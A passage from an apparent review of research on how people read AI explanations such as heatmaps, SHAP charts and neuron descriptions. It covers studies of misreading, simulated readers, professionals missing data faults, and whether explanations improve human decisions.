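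Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because the AI's answers were the same in both. Agreement fell by 7 percentage points when the explanation gave age as the reason for predicting that a young person had a high income, although being young should count against that prediction. Agreement was about 60 points lower when the answer itself was implausible. Chen and colleagues point out that people might have rejected the implausible answers without reading any explanation, and that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. The experiment also measured only agreement, so it can't show whether intuition led to better decisions.

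People therefore need intuition to use explanations, but it can also mislead them. Yang and colleagues' heatmaps helped people detect the AI's mistakes by highlighting areas they didn't expect, but an odd-looking heatmap could also make them doubt a correct answer. The doctor in the previous section approved a faulty model because of what she knew about diabetes, but the same knowledge would have let her spot the fault if her bar chart had shown the direction of the effect.

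### Long words look more important

Some misreadings have little to do with beliefs about the task. For *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each from customer reviews, with every word in a shade of red. They told the workers that darker shades meant more influence on a model, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. They chose the shades at random so that they could separate the effect of colour on the ratings from other influences.

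Colour had by far the strongest effect, as it should. But words with the same colour got different ratings depending on other things:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to a length of about eight letters, perhaps because they have a larger coloured area.
- Words seemed less important in longer sentences, or when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Ratings rose as people worked through the 150 sentences.
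- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than neutral ones.

The last effect looks like the projection that Yang and colleagues describe, since someone judging a review would rely on emotional words. Participants' comments also suggest projection. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real attributions instead of random colours. Apart from colour, only word length had a significant effect in all three studies. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, also found this effect with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia.

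They also found that the colour of one word affects how important a neighbouring word seems. With random colours, a word could seem more important if it formed a phrase with a darker word on its left, as "York" does with "New", but less important if it was next to a darker word outside its phrase. Readers of the toxic comment from an earlier section might therefore overrate "up" because it follows a dark "shut". With real SHAP values, however, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues present their results only as proof that such effects exist.

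Because the distortions are regular, Schuff and colleagues tried to cancel them out. They used their statistical model to lighten words that people would overrate and darken those they would underrate. This removed the drift over the 150 sentences but replaced the word-length effect with a different one. Showing the scores as bars, separate from the text, removed the word-length effect. Most of the other distortions remained after both changes.

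This is a problem for the similarity theory, which uses the heatmap's computed values and so assumes that viewers see them accurately. A complete theory would need a separate stage for perception. *See What I Mean?* (2025) outlines such a theory, in which people can understand an explanation only if the display is legible, they know how to read it and they know the subject.

### Simulating someone who reads attributions

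Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tried to reproduce people's reasoning step by step for tables of data. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's answers, for example whether it would put a wine in the high-quality or low-quality group based on five measurements. Some explanations showed which way each input pushed the answer. Others showed only how important each input was. The students used four strategies:

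| Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Adding up | Weighs the inputs that favour one answer against those that favour the other |
| Recalling by important inputs | Looks at the inputs with the highest scores and remembers cases with similar values |
| Recalling by favourite inputs | Uses the same few inputs every time and ignores the explanation |
| Reading only the scores | Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the values of the inputs |

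The last strategy is a mistake, because a feature can have the same importance score whether its value is high or low. One student decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol. When the explanation showed the direction of each feature's effect, every student who used it added up the scores.

CoAX is a computer model of these strategies. Most of them depend on memory, so each remembered case votes for the answer the AI gave in that case, with a weight of

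weight = e^(−α × distance) × t^(−0.5)

The first part falls exponentially with the distance between two cases, as in the similarity theory. The second part represents forgetting, where t is the time since the person saw the case. A case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago, and very old cases no longer count. The simulated person then picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

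The team tested CoAX on 335 online participants and three datasets. For each set of 18 answers, the team looked for the best-matching strategy and settings. When participants saw directions, CoAX gave their actual answers a typical probability of 73%, compared with 65% for the best of three ordinary machine learning models. When participants saw only importance, the figures were 68% and 55%.

But CoAX has more adjustable settings than the ordinary models, which makes a close match easier. The team report a score that penalises extra settings, where lower is better. For explanations with directions, two of the ordinary models scored 21.3 and 22.3 and CoAX scored 25.7, although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best. CoAX narrowly led for the other kinds of explanation. The researchers scored CoAX on the same answers they had used to choose its settings, so these scores don't show how well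 it would predict someone's next answer.

CoAX does better at describing groups. Bin Rawshan and colleagues created simulated participants with the same mix of strategies as the real ones, and the two groups' accuracy had a correlation of 0.988 across conditions. The match was looser in absolute terms, as these figures for correct predictions of the AI's answers show:

| Explanation on screen | Income (real / simulated) | Forest type (real / simulated) | Wine (real / simulated) |
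|---|---|---|---|
| With directions | 85.8% / 78.9% | 94.7% / 96.4% | 83.8% / 80.9% |
| Importance only | 80.1% / 77.4% | 61.7% / 64.6% | 65.4% / 65.8% |
| None | 68.4% / 60.5% | 58.0% / 55.8% | 61.3% / 64.8% |

About 14% of participants were best described as guessing at random. Among people who saw importance scores, 22% to 35% seemed to ignore them and rely on their favourite inputs. A prediction that assumes everyone reads the explanation will therefore be wrong about many people.

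The same researchers applied this approach to other kinds of explanation in *Rules or Weights?* (2026), with 340 participants. Participants saw a decision tree, the weights of a formula, or both. When the task was to predict the AI's answer, the simulated groups' accuracy was typically within 1.8 percentage points of the real groups', with a correlation of 0.91. Participants also had to change one input to get a different answer from the AI, as a refused loan applicant would want to do. On that task, the typical error was 5.5 points and the correlation was 0.72.

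### Screening explanations before a study

Simulated readers cost almost nothing, so researchers could use them to discard poor explanations before paying real participants. If the similarity theory predicts that a heatmap will push most viewers towards the wrong answer, it makes sense to try a different heatmap before recruiting anyone. The saving is limited, however, because people still have to draw on every photograph before the theory can be applied.

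Bin Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to explore questions that would be expensive to study with people, such as what happens when a case has nine inputs instead of five. On the wine data, simulated participants without explanations did worse as the number of inputs grew, while those who saw directions did better. The team describes such results as hypotheses that only studies with real users can confirm.

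Researchers can also use a language model as the reader. *ConSim* (2025) does this for concept-based explanations and likewise treats the results as an approximation that may justify a later study with people. But its prompts give each concept's importance as one of four levels, so the language model can't be misled by the size of a coloured box. This kind of screening would therefore miss the distortions Schuff and colleagues found.

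A harder test would be to use a model to choose between explanations and then check that choice with new participants. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Bin Rawshan and colleagues did this.

The models also leave out much of what people read into explanations. They predict which answer someone will give about the AI's output, or which input someone will change, but not whether people will notice that an explanation can't settle a question. A simulated participant in CoAX has to choose one of two labels and can't answer "cannot infer". None of these models would have predicted how the people interviewed about the credit limit misread the counterfactual.

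An accurate model of readers could also be misused. Under the similarity theory, the most persuasive heatmap for any answer is the one people would have drawn themselves, and anyone could produce it without examining the AI. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest training explanation methods on the decisions of simulated users. If the training rewarded only how well those users predicted the AI's output, it could produce something like the punctuation heatmaps in the first section, which help people without describing the AI. Developers would therefore have to test faithfulness separately.

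## Do data scientists, doctors and researchers fill the gaps too?

Most of the people who misread explanations in the last two sections were laypeople or students. Professionals know more about models or the subject, and they can often check what an explanation seems to show. But studies of data scientists, doctors and AI researchers describe much the same habit of seeing a pattern, attaching a story to it and not running a test that could prove the story wrong.

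### A strange peak at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into an exercise in which a model used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model while the researchers watched. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is readable by design because it adds up one curve for each input.

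The researchers scored generously, counting a participant as having found a problem if their answer to the question about it expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| For 10% of the high earners, the average age, 38, replaced the real age | 4 |
| Three different names for the same kind of federal job | 1 |
| Education appeared twice, in two forms | 3 |
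| Arbitrary bands replaced the exact working hours | 3 |
| The data came from 1994 and might not suit current use | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The questions about the last two problems nearly revealed them. One question was whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. The other four problems were faults in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

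The replaced ages made the predictions jump at exactly 38. One participant saw this and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a check and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But that check used the same altered ages as the model, so its result would have matched SHAP's whether or not the data was sound. Counting how many people in the data were 38 would have been a better test.

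Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least influential appeared to be the most influential. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had evidently paid some attention to the charts. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and just as willing to put the model into use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of people rated the model closer to ready than not.

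Their comments show how they filled the gaps. One participant who saw the real charts approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because they are "more likely to inherit assets". Another, who saw the rearranged charts, decided that a high predicted income for a white, married, college-educated person "makes actual sense". For each type of chart, at most 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the scores measured.

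The participants had nothing to lose if the model failed. People responsible for a real model might check it more carefully, but there is some workplace evidence to the contrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites fieldwork by Passi and Jackson in a corporate data science team. When some importance scores looked odd, a data scientist reminded the others that machine learning models don't approach data as humans do. That is true, but if people treat sensible scores as evidence for a model and odd ones only as a sign that it works differently from people, no score can count against it.

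### Two dermatologists and 100 melanomas

Doctors usually judge a heatmap by whether it marks the places they would look at themselves. A review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), states that "explanations allow physicians to validate predictions against established knowledge". One clinical study quantified such judgements, and its details show that they reveal little about the model.

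*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) used 100 photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, that a model had classified correctly. Two dermatologists, both members of the research team, scored each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, irregular borders and variety of colour, which doctors use to recognise melanoma. They then scored heatmaps from five methods for asymmetry and for how much of the border they highlighted. Equal scores for the lesion and the heatmap counted as total agreement, a difference of 1 as partial agreement, and only a difference of 2 as no agreement. For colour, the dermatologists directly judged how well the heatmap matched the abnormal areas, "as if they had a saliency map in their minds". Yang and colleagues' theory, described in the previous section, says people read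 heatmaps in almost exactly this way.

GradCAM did best overall, with total agreement in 40% of cases, partial agreement in 54% and none in 6%. That is at least partial agreement in 94% of cases, but two scores picked at random from 0, 1 and 2 would agree at least partly 78% of the time.

Some of the agreement also came from the usual shape of a method's maps. LIME divides an image into irregular patches, so its maps are almost never symmetrical. Melanomas are often asymmetrical too, and LIME agreed at least partly with the dermatologists on asymmetry in 97.5% of cases. Eigen-CAM often drew a rectangle over the lesion, which usually covered the abnormal colours along with everything else. Eigen-CAM therefore scored best on colour, with at least partial agreement in 98% of cases. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues concede that these two results may not reflect true matches.

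Agreement is evidence that a model uses abnormal colours only if it would be less likely for a model that ignores those colours. A rectangle that covers the whole lesion agrees whether or not the model uses them. The other methods have the same problem to some degree, because software had cut away most of the background before the photographs reached the model. Almost any map would fall mainly on the lesion, where a dermatologist looks.

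The team hid the names of the methods from the dermatologists to limit confirmation bias. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the dermatologists still couldn't tell a map that reflects the model's workings from one that happens to have the right shape. Every photograph showed a melanoma that the model had recognised, so the study cannot show whether the maps look different when the model is wrong. Its results are good evidence of which heatmaps dermatologists find plausible. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues call the maps' outputs "trustworthy", but supporting that claim would require tests of the model itself. Whether heatmaps improve doctors' diagnoses is a separate question, and the next section covers trials that measure it.

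### Does the agent aim for the tunnel?

AI researchers can change a model's input at will, so they have less excuse for relying on how a heatmap looks. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents, which are programs that learn to play video games. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained what it had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

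Some of the claims would be hard to test. One paper explained that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. It is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood the diver.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories on an agent they had trained, using versions of the games in which they could move objects and change the score.

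In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. The heatmap was bright around the tunnel, which fits the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that claim is right, the heatmap should stay bright around the tunnel wherever it is. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness around the tunnel varied with its position. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle. The general claim therefore failed, though the agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one familiar place.

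The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score on the screen was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to track where it was in the game. When the researchers froze the score, randomised it or made it count down, the agent earned less, usually because it died early. So the score affected how the agent played, but the score's brightness hardly changed and did not predict how badly the agent would do.

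To the researchers watching the game, enemies also seemed to get brighter as they approached the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. But over 1,000 frames, brightness correlated only weakly with distance, positively for some enemies and negatively for others. Moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to their brightness.

These tests cover one kind of agent and two games, so they don't prove that the 43 untested claims in the literature are false. But they show that a careful observer can see a relationship in a heatmap that measurements don't support. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

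### The neuron that changed its meaning

Researchers who study the inside of language models face a similar temptation. The model BERT can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and researchers call each position in the list a neuron. They often try to work out what a neuron responds to by reading the sentences that give it the highest values.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neuron 221 with questions from the website Quora. The top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so the neuron seemed to detect song titles or questions of that form. When they tested the same model with sentences from Wikipedia, the top results described historical events and began with a date. With sentences from novels, the top results described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone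 who had looked only at the Quora results would have had a clear and well-supported but wrong account of the neuron.

To find out how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. They didn't know whether a set contained a direction's top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people saw a pattern |
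|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A random direction looked just as meaningful as a neuron, even though it is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons and there is no reason to expect it to stand for an idea. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The patterns were mostly real, since they were much rarer in random sentences, but they weren't the meaning of the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT places the four collections in separate regions of its space of possible sentences, and they argue that similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to one another and share a pattern. In another collection, the furthest sentences come from a different region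 and tend to share a different pattern.

People also contributed some patterns of their own. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the two saw a pattern.

They recommend checking an interpretation on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that it largely avoids the illusion by using a varied collection and studying only neurons that promote a particular next word. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text. The same risk applies to descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Scoring them on new passages offers little protection if those passages come from the same kind of text as the old ones.

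### Why the stories go untested

In each of these cases, the story implied something that a fairly simple test could have contradicted:

| What people saw | Story | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted income jumps at 38 | People really earn more at 38 | Look for an unnatural number of 38-year-olds in the data |
| Heatmap covers abnormal colours | The model recognises melanoma by its colours | Even out the colours and see whether the output changes |
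| Heatmap is bright around the tunnel | The agent aims at tunnels | Move the tunnel |
| Top sentences are about songs | The neuron detects questions about songs | Look at other kinds of text |

Confirmation bias is the usual explanation for why people skip such tests. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that data scientists who have spent a long time designing a model readily accept explanations that match what they already believe about it. Atrey and colleagues think that researchers' expectations strongly influence which game objects and strategies they see in a heatmap.

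Confirmation bias fits the tunnel and the melanomas well, because people knew in advance what a sensible agent or model ought to use. It fits neuron 221 less well, because nobody expected a neuron for song titles. The researchers had assumed only that a consistent pattern would reveal what the neuron had learned. Confirmation bias alone doesn't explain the rearranged charts either. It should lead people to reject explanations that contradict their beliefs, but many participants found a way to make sense of those too.

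A simpler possibility is that people stop once they have an answer that seems good enough. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this with 119 machine learning practitioners and a similar faulty census dataset. One group had no ready-made explanations and had to write or find code if they wanted any. The other four groups had SHAP charts, GAM charts or one of two interactive tools. The group without ready-made explanations spent about 20 minutes on five multiple-choice questions and got 59% right. The other groups spent 3 to 5 minutes and got between 41% and 44% right.

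The comparison was somewhat unfair to the charts. The researchers gave each question a wrong answer that would look obvious to someone glancing at the charts, and the group without charts was less exposed to it. Still, mistaking a chart's most obvious feature for the answer is a realistic error, and the difference in time suggests that the tools led people to stop investigating early. The interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would encourage more careful thought, did no better than the static charts.

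### Does expertise help?

Knowing the subject could affect gap-filling differently from knowing the explanation method. A dermatologist may be an expert on melanoma and know nothing about GradCAM, while many engineers understand GradCAM but know little about melanoma.

Subject knowledge helps people notice that something is odd, but they also use it to make up stories that fill the gaps. The participant who thought of inheritances was using ordinary knowledge about widowhood. One practitioner in Kaur, Conrad and colleagues' experiment wrote that, having seen similar datasets before, "I am able to guess which features may be correlated". None of these studies compared people who knew the subject with people who didn't, so they can't show which effect is larger.

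The dermatologists noticed some of the faults that their own agreement scores had not shown. Both ranked LIME and Eigen-CAM in the bottom two, although LIME had come second for overall agreement, and one remarked that Eigen-CAM "creates a rectangle over the central area". But noticing the rectangle requires no knowledge of skin. They had learned something about each method by looking at 100 of its maps.

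Evidence is mixed on whether knowledge of models and methods helps. In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. They were also less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Kaur, Nori and colleagues call this correlation strong, but it was only −0.17. Individuals varied a great deal. Someone with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts, while someone with two months' experience worried about the peak in the late thirties. The newcomer wrongly guessed that the cause was a boom that had benefited one particular group, but was right to be suspicious.

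In the 2024 experiment, people who had spent more hours with explanation tools were less likely to choose the answer that the charts made look obvious. But experience did not prevent this mistake, and it accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Doubt was a slightly better predictor than experience, with people who were less sure of their answers, or who suspected errors in the data, tending to get more questions right.

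Experience may not make up for a confusing display either. A data scientist in the 2020 study asked of a force plot, which lines up the features' contributions along a single axis, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" Collaris, Liang and Willemsen later compared three ways to show feature importance in two experiments with 546 people. Bar charts and waterfall plots worked equally well, but force plots seemed to work worse, whatever the participants' skills and experience.

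In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on records of the Titanic's passengers. The novices answered 81% of the questions about the data and model correctly and the experts 74%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. Both groups were similarly confident. The researchers' observations of how the participants worked are more informative. Novices examined the SHAP charts thoroughly and let them guide the exploration, which risks over-reliance. Experts started with hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively, which made them more critical but also more rigid.

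"Expert" is a relative term here, since the participants were all between 21 and 30 and the groups differed mainly in their scores on a test of AI knowledge. In an earlier round of recruitment through public forums, Naqvi and colleagues received 400 responses with high scores on this test, but interviews revealed that most of these people lacked the knowledge their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The 2024 experiment recruited on social media, relied on participants' ratings of their own experience and did not interview them. If some participants overrated themselves, the experiment could have missed a real benefit of expertise.

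## Do explanations help people understand a model or decide better?

People who misread an explanation may still do better with it than without it. Researchers have compared how well people with and without explanations predict a model's output, notice its errors and hidden flaws, and make their own decisions when the model advises them. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. A bank employee who knows the loan formula can predict every refusal, but she can't tell which refused applicants would have repaid. Another employee could make good decisions by always agreeing with an accurate model that he doesn't understand.

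### Predicting the model's answers

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether an image network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants could study 12 similar photographs, including some the network had got wrong. Half also saw heatmaps for these examples. The group with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for the group without, a barely statistically significant difference.

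Both figures are low. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs (correctly in six and wrongly in four), so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. With or without heatmaps, participants overestimated the network. They expected it to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of the photographs, and they did worse than a coin toss at predicting its mistakes.

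The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Of the features listed by people who saw heatmaps, 84% were things a heatmap can mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% for people who didn't see them. But Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that people can know a feature matters without knowing how far the score would fall without it. A heatmap also can't mark the contrast or lighting of a whole photograph.

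Heatmaps were more helpful in two of the three tasks that Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave to 1,150 online workers. Participants saw 15 training images with the network's answers, in three rounds of five. After each round they predicted its answers for seven new images, this time without explanations. The researchers compared six heatmap methods with no explanation. These are the shares of correct predictions after the last round:

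| What the network had to tell apart | No heatmaps | Most successful heatmap method |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 63% | 84% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 79% | 86% |
| Two species of fox | 59% | 63% |

In the first task, the network relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. In the second, the leaves differed only in details such as their veins and edges. Several methods helped significantly in each, but none did in the third task, where the network often confused the two foxes. Another group saw maps of eye-catching areas, which the researchers drew without using the network. They did about as well as people who saw no maps, so the gains didn't come just from having something extra to look at.

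Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed with the foxes because they show only a location, the same limitation described earlier for chest X-rays. The location is enough when the heatmap for "wolf" covers the snow, but when a heatmap covers a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their width or their pointed shape matters. The researchers also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. But the study had only three tasks, so some other difference between the fox task and the other two could be responsible.

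The CoAX experiment described earlier found an even larger gain on one tabular dataset when participants saw which way each input pushed the model's answer. But they could see the explanations while they predicted, and could often get the answer by adding up the contributions. An explanation that gives away the answer can produce a perfect score without teaching anyone how the model works, so Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during their tests.

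### Noticing errors and flaws

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 studies of how heatmaps over images affect what people can do. In one, from 2018, researchers trained image networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words printed on them. They then tested the networks on photographs without words to find out whether each relied more on the picture or the word. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the word had been. They correctly identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wrong answers were about as likely as right ones to be given with high confidence.

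That experiment tested only two heatmap methods, in a paper that introduced a competing kind of explanation. Across the whole review, Müller found the most consistent benefits in tasks like this one, where people look for a fault or bias in a model. In several experiments, heatmaps made people more likely to report that a model relied on a misleading clue. Heatmaps also made people less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, though they didn't reject it completely. Professional developers said in interviews that heatmaps helped them form and test hypotheses about their models.

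Whether heatmaps help people judge a model seems to depend on what is wrong with it. A heatmap that covers only the snow around a wolf is easy to read. When a heatmap partly covers both a cab and its caption, viewers have to judge which is brighter. In one experiment that Müller describes, heatmaps helped people judge models that relied on a misleading clue, but not models with wrongly labelled training data or reset weights. When judging models with the other two faults, participants tended to ignore the heatmaps and look only at the answers.

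Finding one fault can also stop people from looking for others. According to Müller, some developers stopped searching after they saw an apparent problem in a few heatmaps. Ready-made charts seemed to have a similar effect on the practitioners described in the previous section.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who saw heatmaps with people who didn't. Heatmaps had some benefit in 55% of these, some disadvantage in 30% and no effect on at least one measure in 70%. The percentages overlap because many studies had mixed results. Müller warns against reading much into them, since they don't show how large or consistent the effects were. She also set no minimum standard of quality for the studies, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis of performance.

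Her comparison of tasks is more informative. Heatmaps usually helped people judge the AI only when it was wrong, and they helped people judge the image itself, for example by naming a bird or finding a tumour, only when the AI was right. Even then, benefits were rare. The main exception was teaching, where people who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test.

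### Better decisions or more agreement?

If explanations help people only when the AI is right, the benefit may come from persuasion. Anything that makes people agree more often with an accurate AI will make them more accurate, whether or not they understand the AI.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this could account for many earlier successes. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers. This problem for research on explanations grows more common as models become more accurate than the people they advise.

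To get around this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw various explanations.

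On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence were right 89% of the time, so they must have combined their own judgement with the AI's. People who also saw highlights of the words that supported the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, none of the explanations, even those a person had written or selected, was significantly better than showing only the AI's answers and confidence.

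One reason is that gains and losses cancelled out. For the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. For the book reviews, the same kind of explanation made people about 5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these participants had learned to rely on the AI less, because most of its mistakes were easy to spot and participants learned the right answer after each decision.

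One of the researchers wrote the LSAT explanations or took them from a preparation book, and they argued for wrong answers as well as right ones. They didn't describe how the AI had chosen its answer. The LSAT results are therefore better evidence that a good argument can persuade people of a wrong answer than that a faithful explanation would.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations should be most valuable when a model is systematically wrong and a knowledgeable person could notice why. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. For some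 patients, they also saw predictions from either a standard AI model or one the researchers had deliberately biased. Randomly chosen clinicians also saw heatmaps over the chest X-rays.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

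With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the harm the model did.

Unfaithful heatmaps are probably not to blame. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To benefit from the heatmaps, a clinician had to realise that the model was using bones to estimate age, and age to predict pneumonia. The heatmaps showed only which parts of the image the model used. People had the same difficulty with the foxes' ears.

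Two smaller studies of specialists found little benefit from explanations even without a deliberately biased model. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an AI's suggestions strongly influenced the drug doses that 86 intensive-care doctors chose, but showing the doctors which inputs had mattered did not increase that influence. This result does not show whether the doses were better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% accurate when heatmaps were added to the predictions. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

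### Experts who did better with heatmaps

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues found clear benefits from explanations in two preregistered experiments with experts doing realistic work. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and half of each group also saw a heatmap.

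Defects and lesions were rare, so the team measured balanced accuracy, which averages people's accuracy on items with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on items without one.

| | Workers, score only | Workers with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
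| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers who saw heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, without taking any longer. Nearly three quarters of them beat the AI, which scored 95.6% on its own. The heatmaps can't just have persuaded workers to agree more often, because they would then also have accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

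The radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Their agreement with the AI rose by about 10 points when it was right and 7 points when it was wrong. They became more accurate because the AI was usually right, the same pattern Bansal and colleagues found for the beer reviews. They missed no more lesions than the radiologists without heatmaps, and their improvement came from fewer false alarms. The improvement is still useful, but it is weaker evidence that the heatmaps helped them judge the AI.

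The factory heatmaps marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. A worker with about ten seconds for each board could check those places for a missing component. The heatmaps may have helped by showing workers where to look, without teaching them anything about the AI. Senoner and colleagues regard the heatmap as adding no information to the score for the AI, but the location is very useful to a person searching a circuit board. The benefit didn't depend on professional experience. When the team repeated the factory task with online workers, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory staff.

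### When checking is cheap

The idea that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check also explains why some fail. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. When an AI answers a question about a text, an explanation that takes as long to read as the text saves no effort, and many people will just accept the answer.

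In one experiment, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the path to it highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

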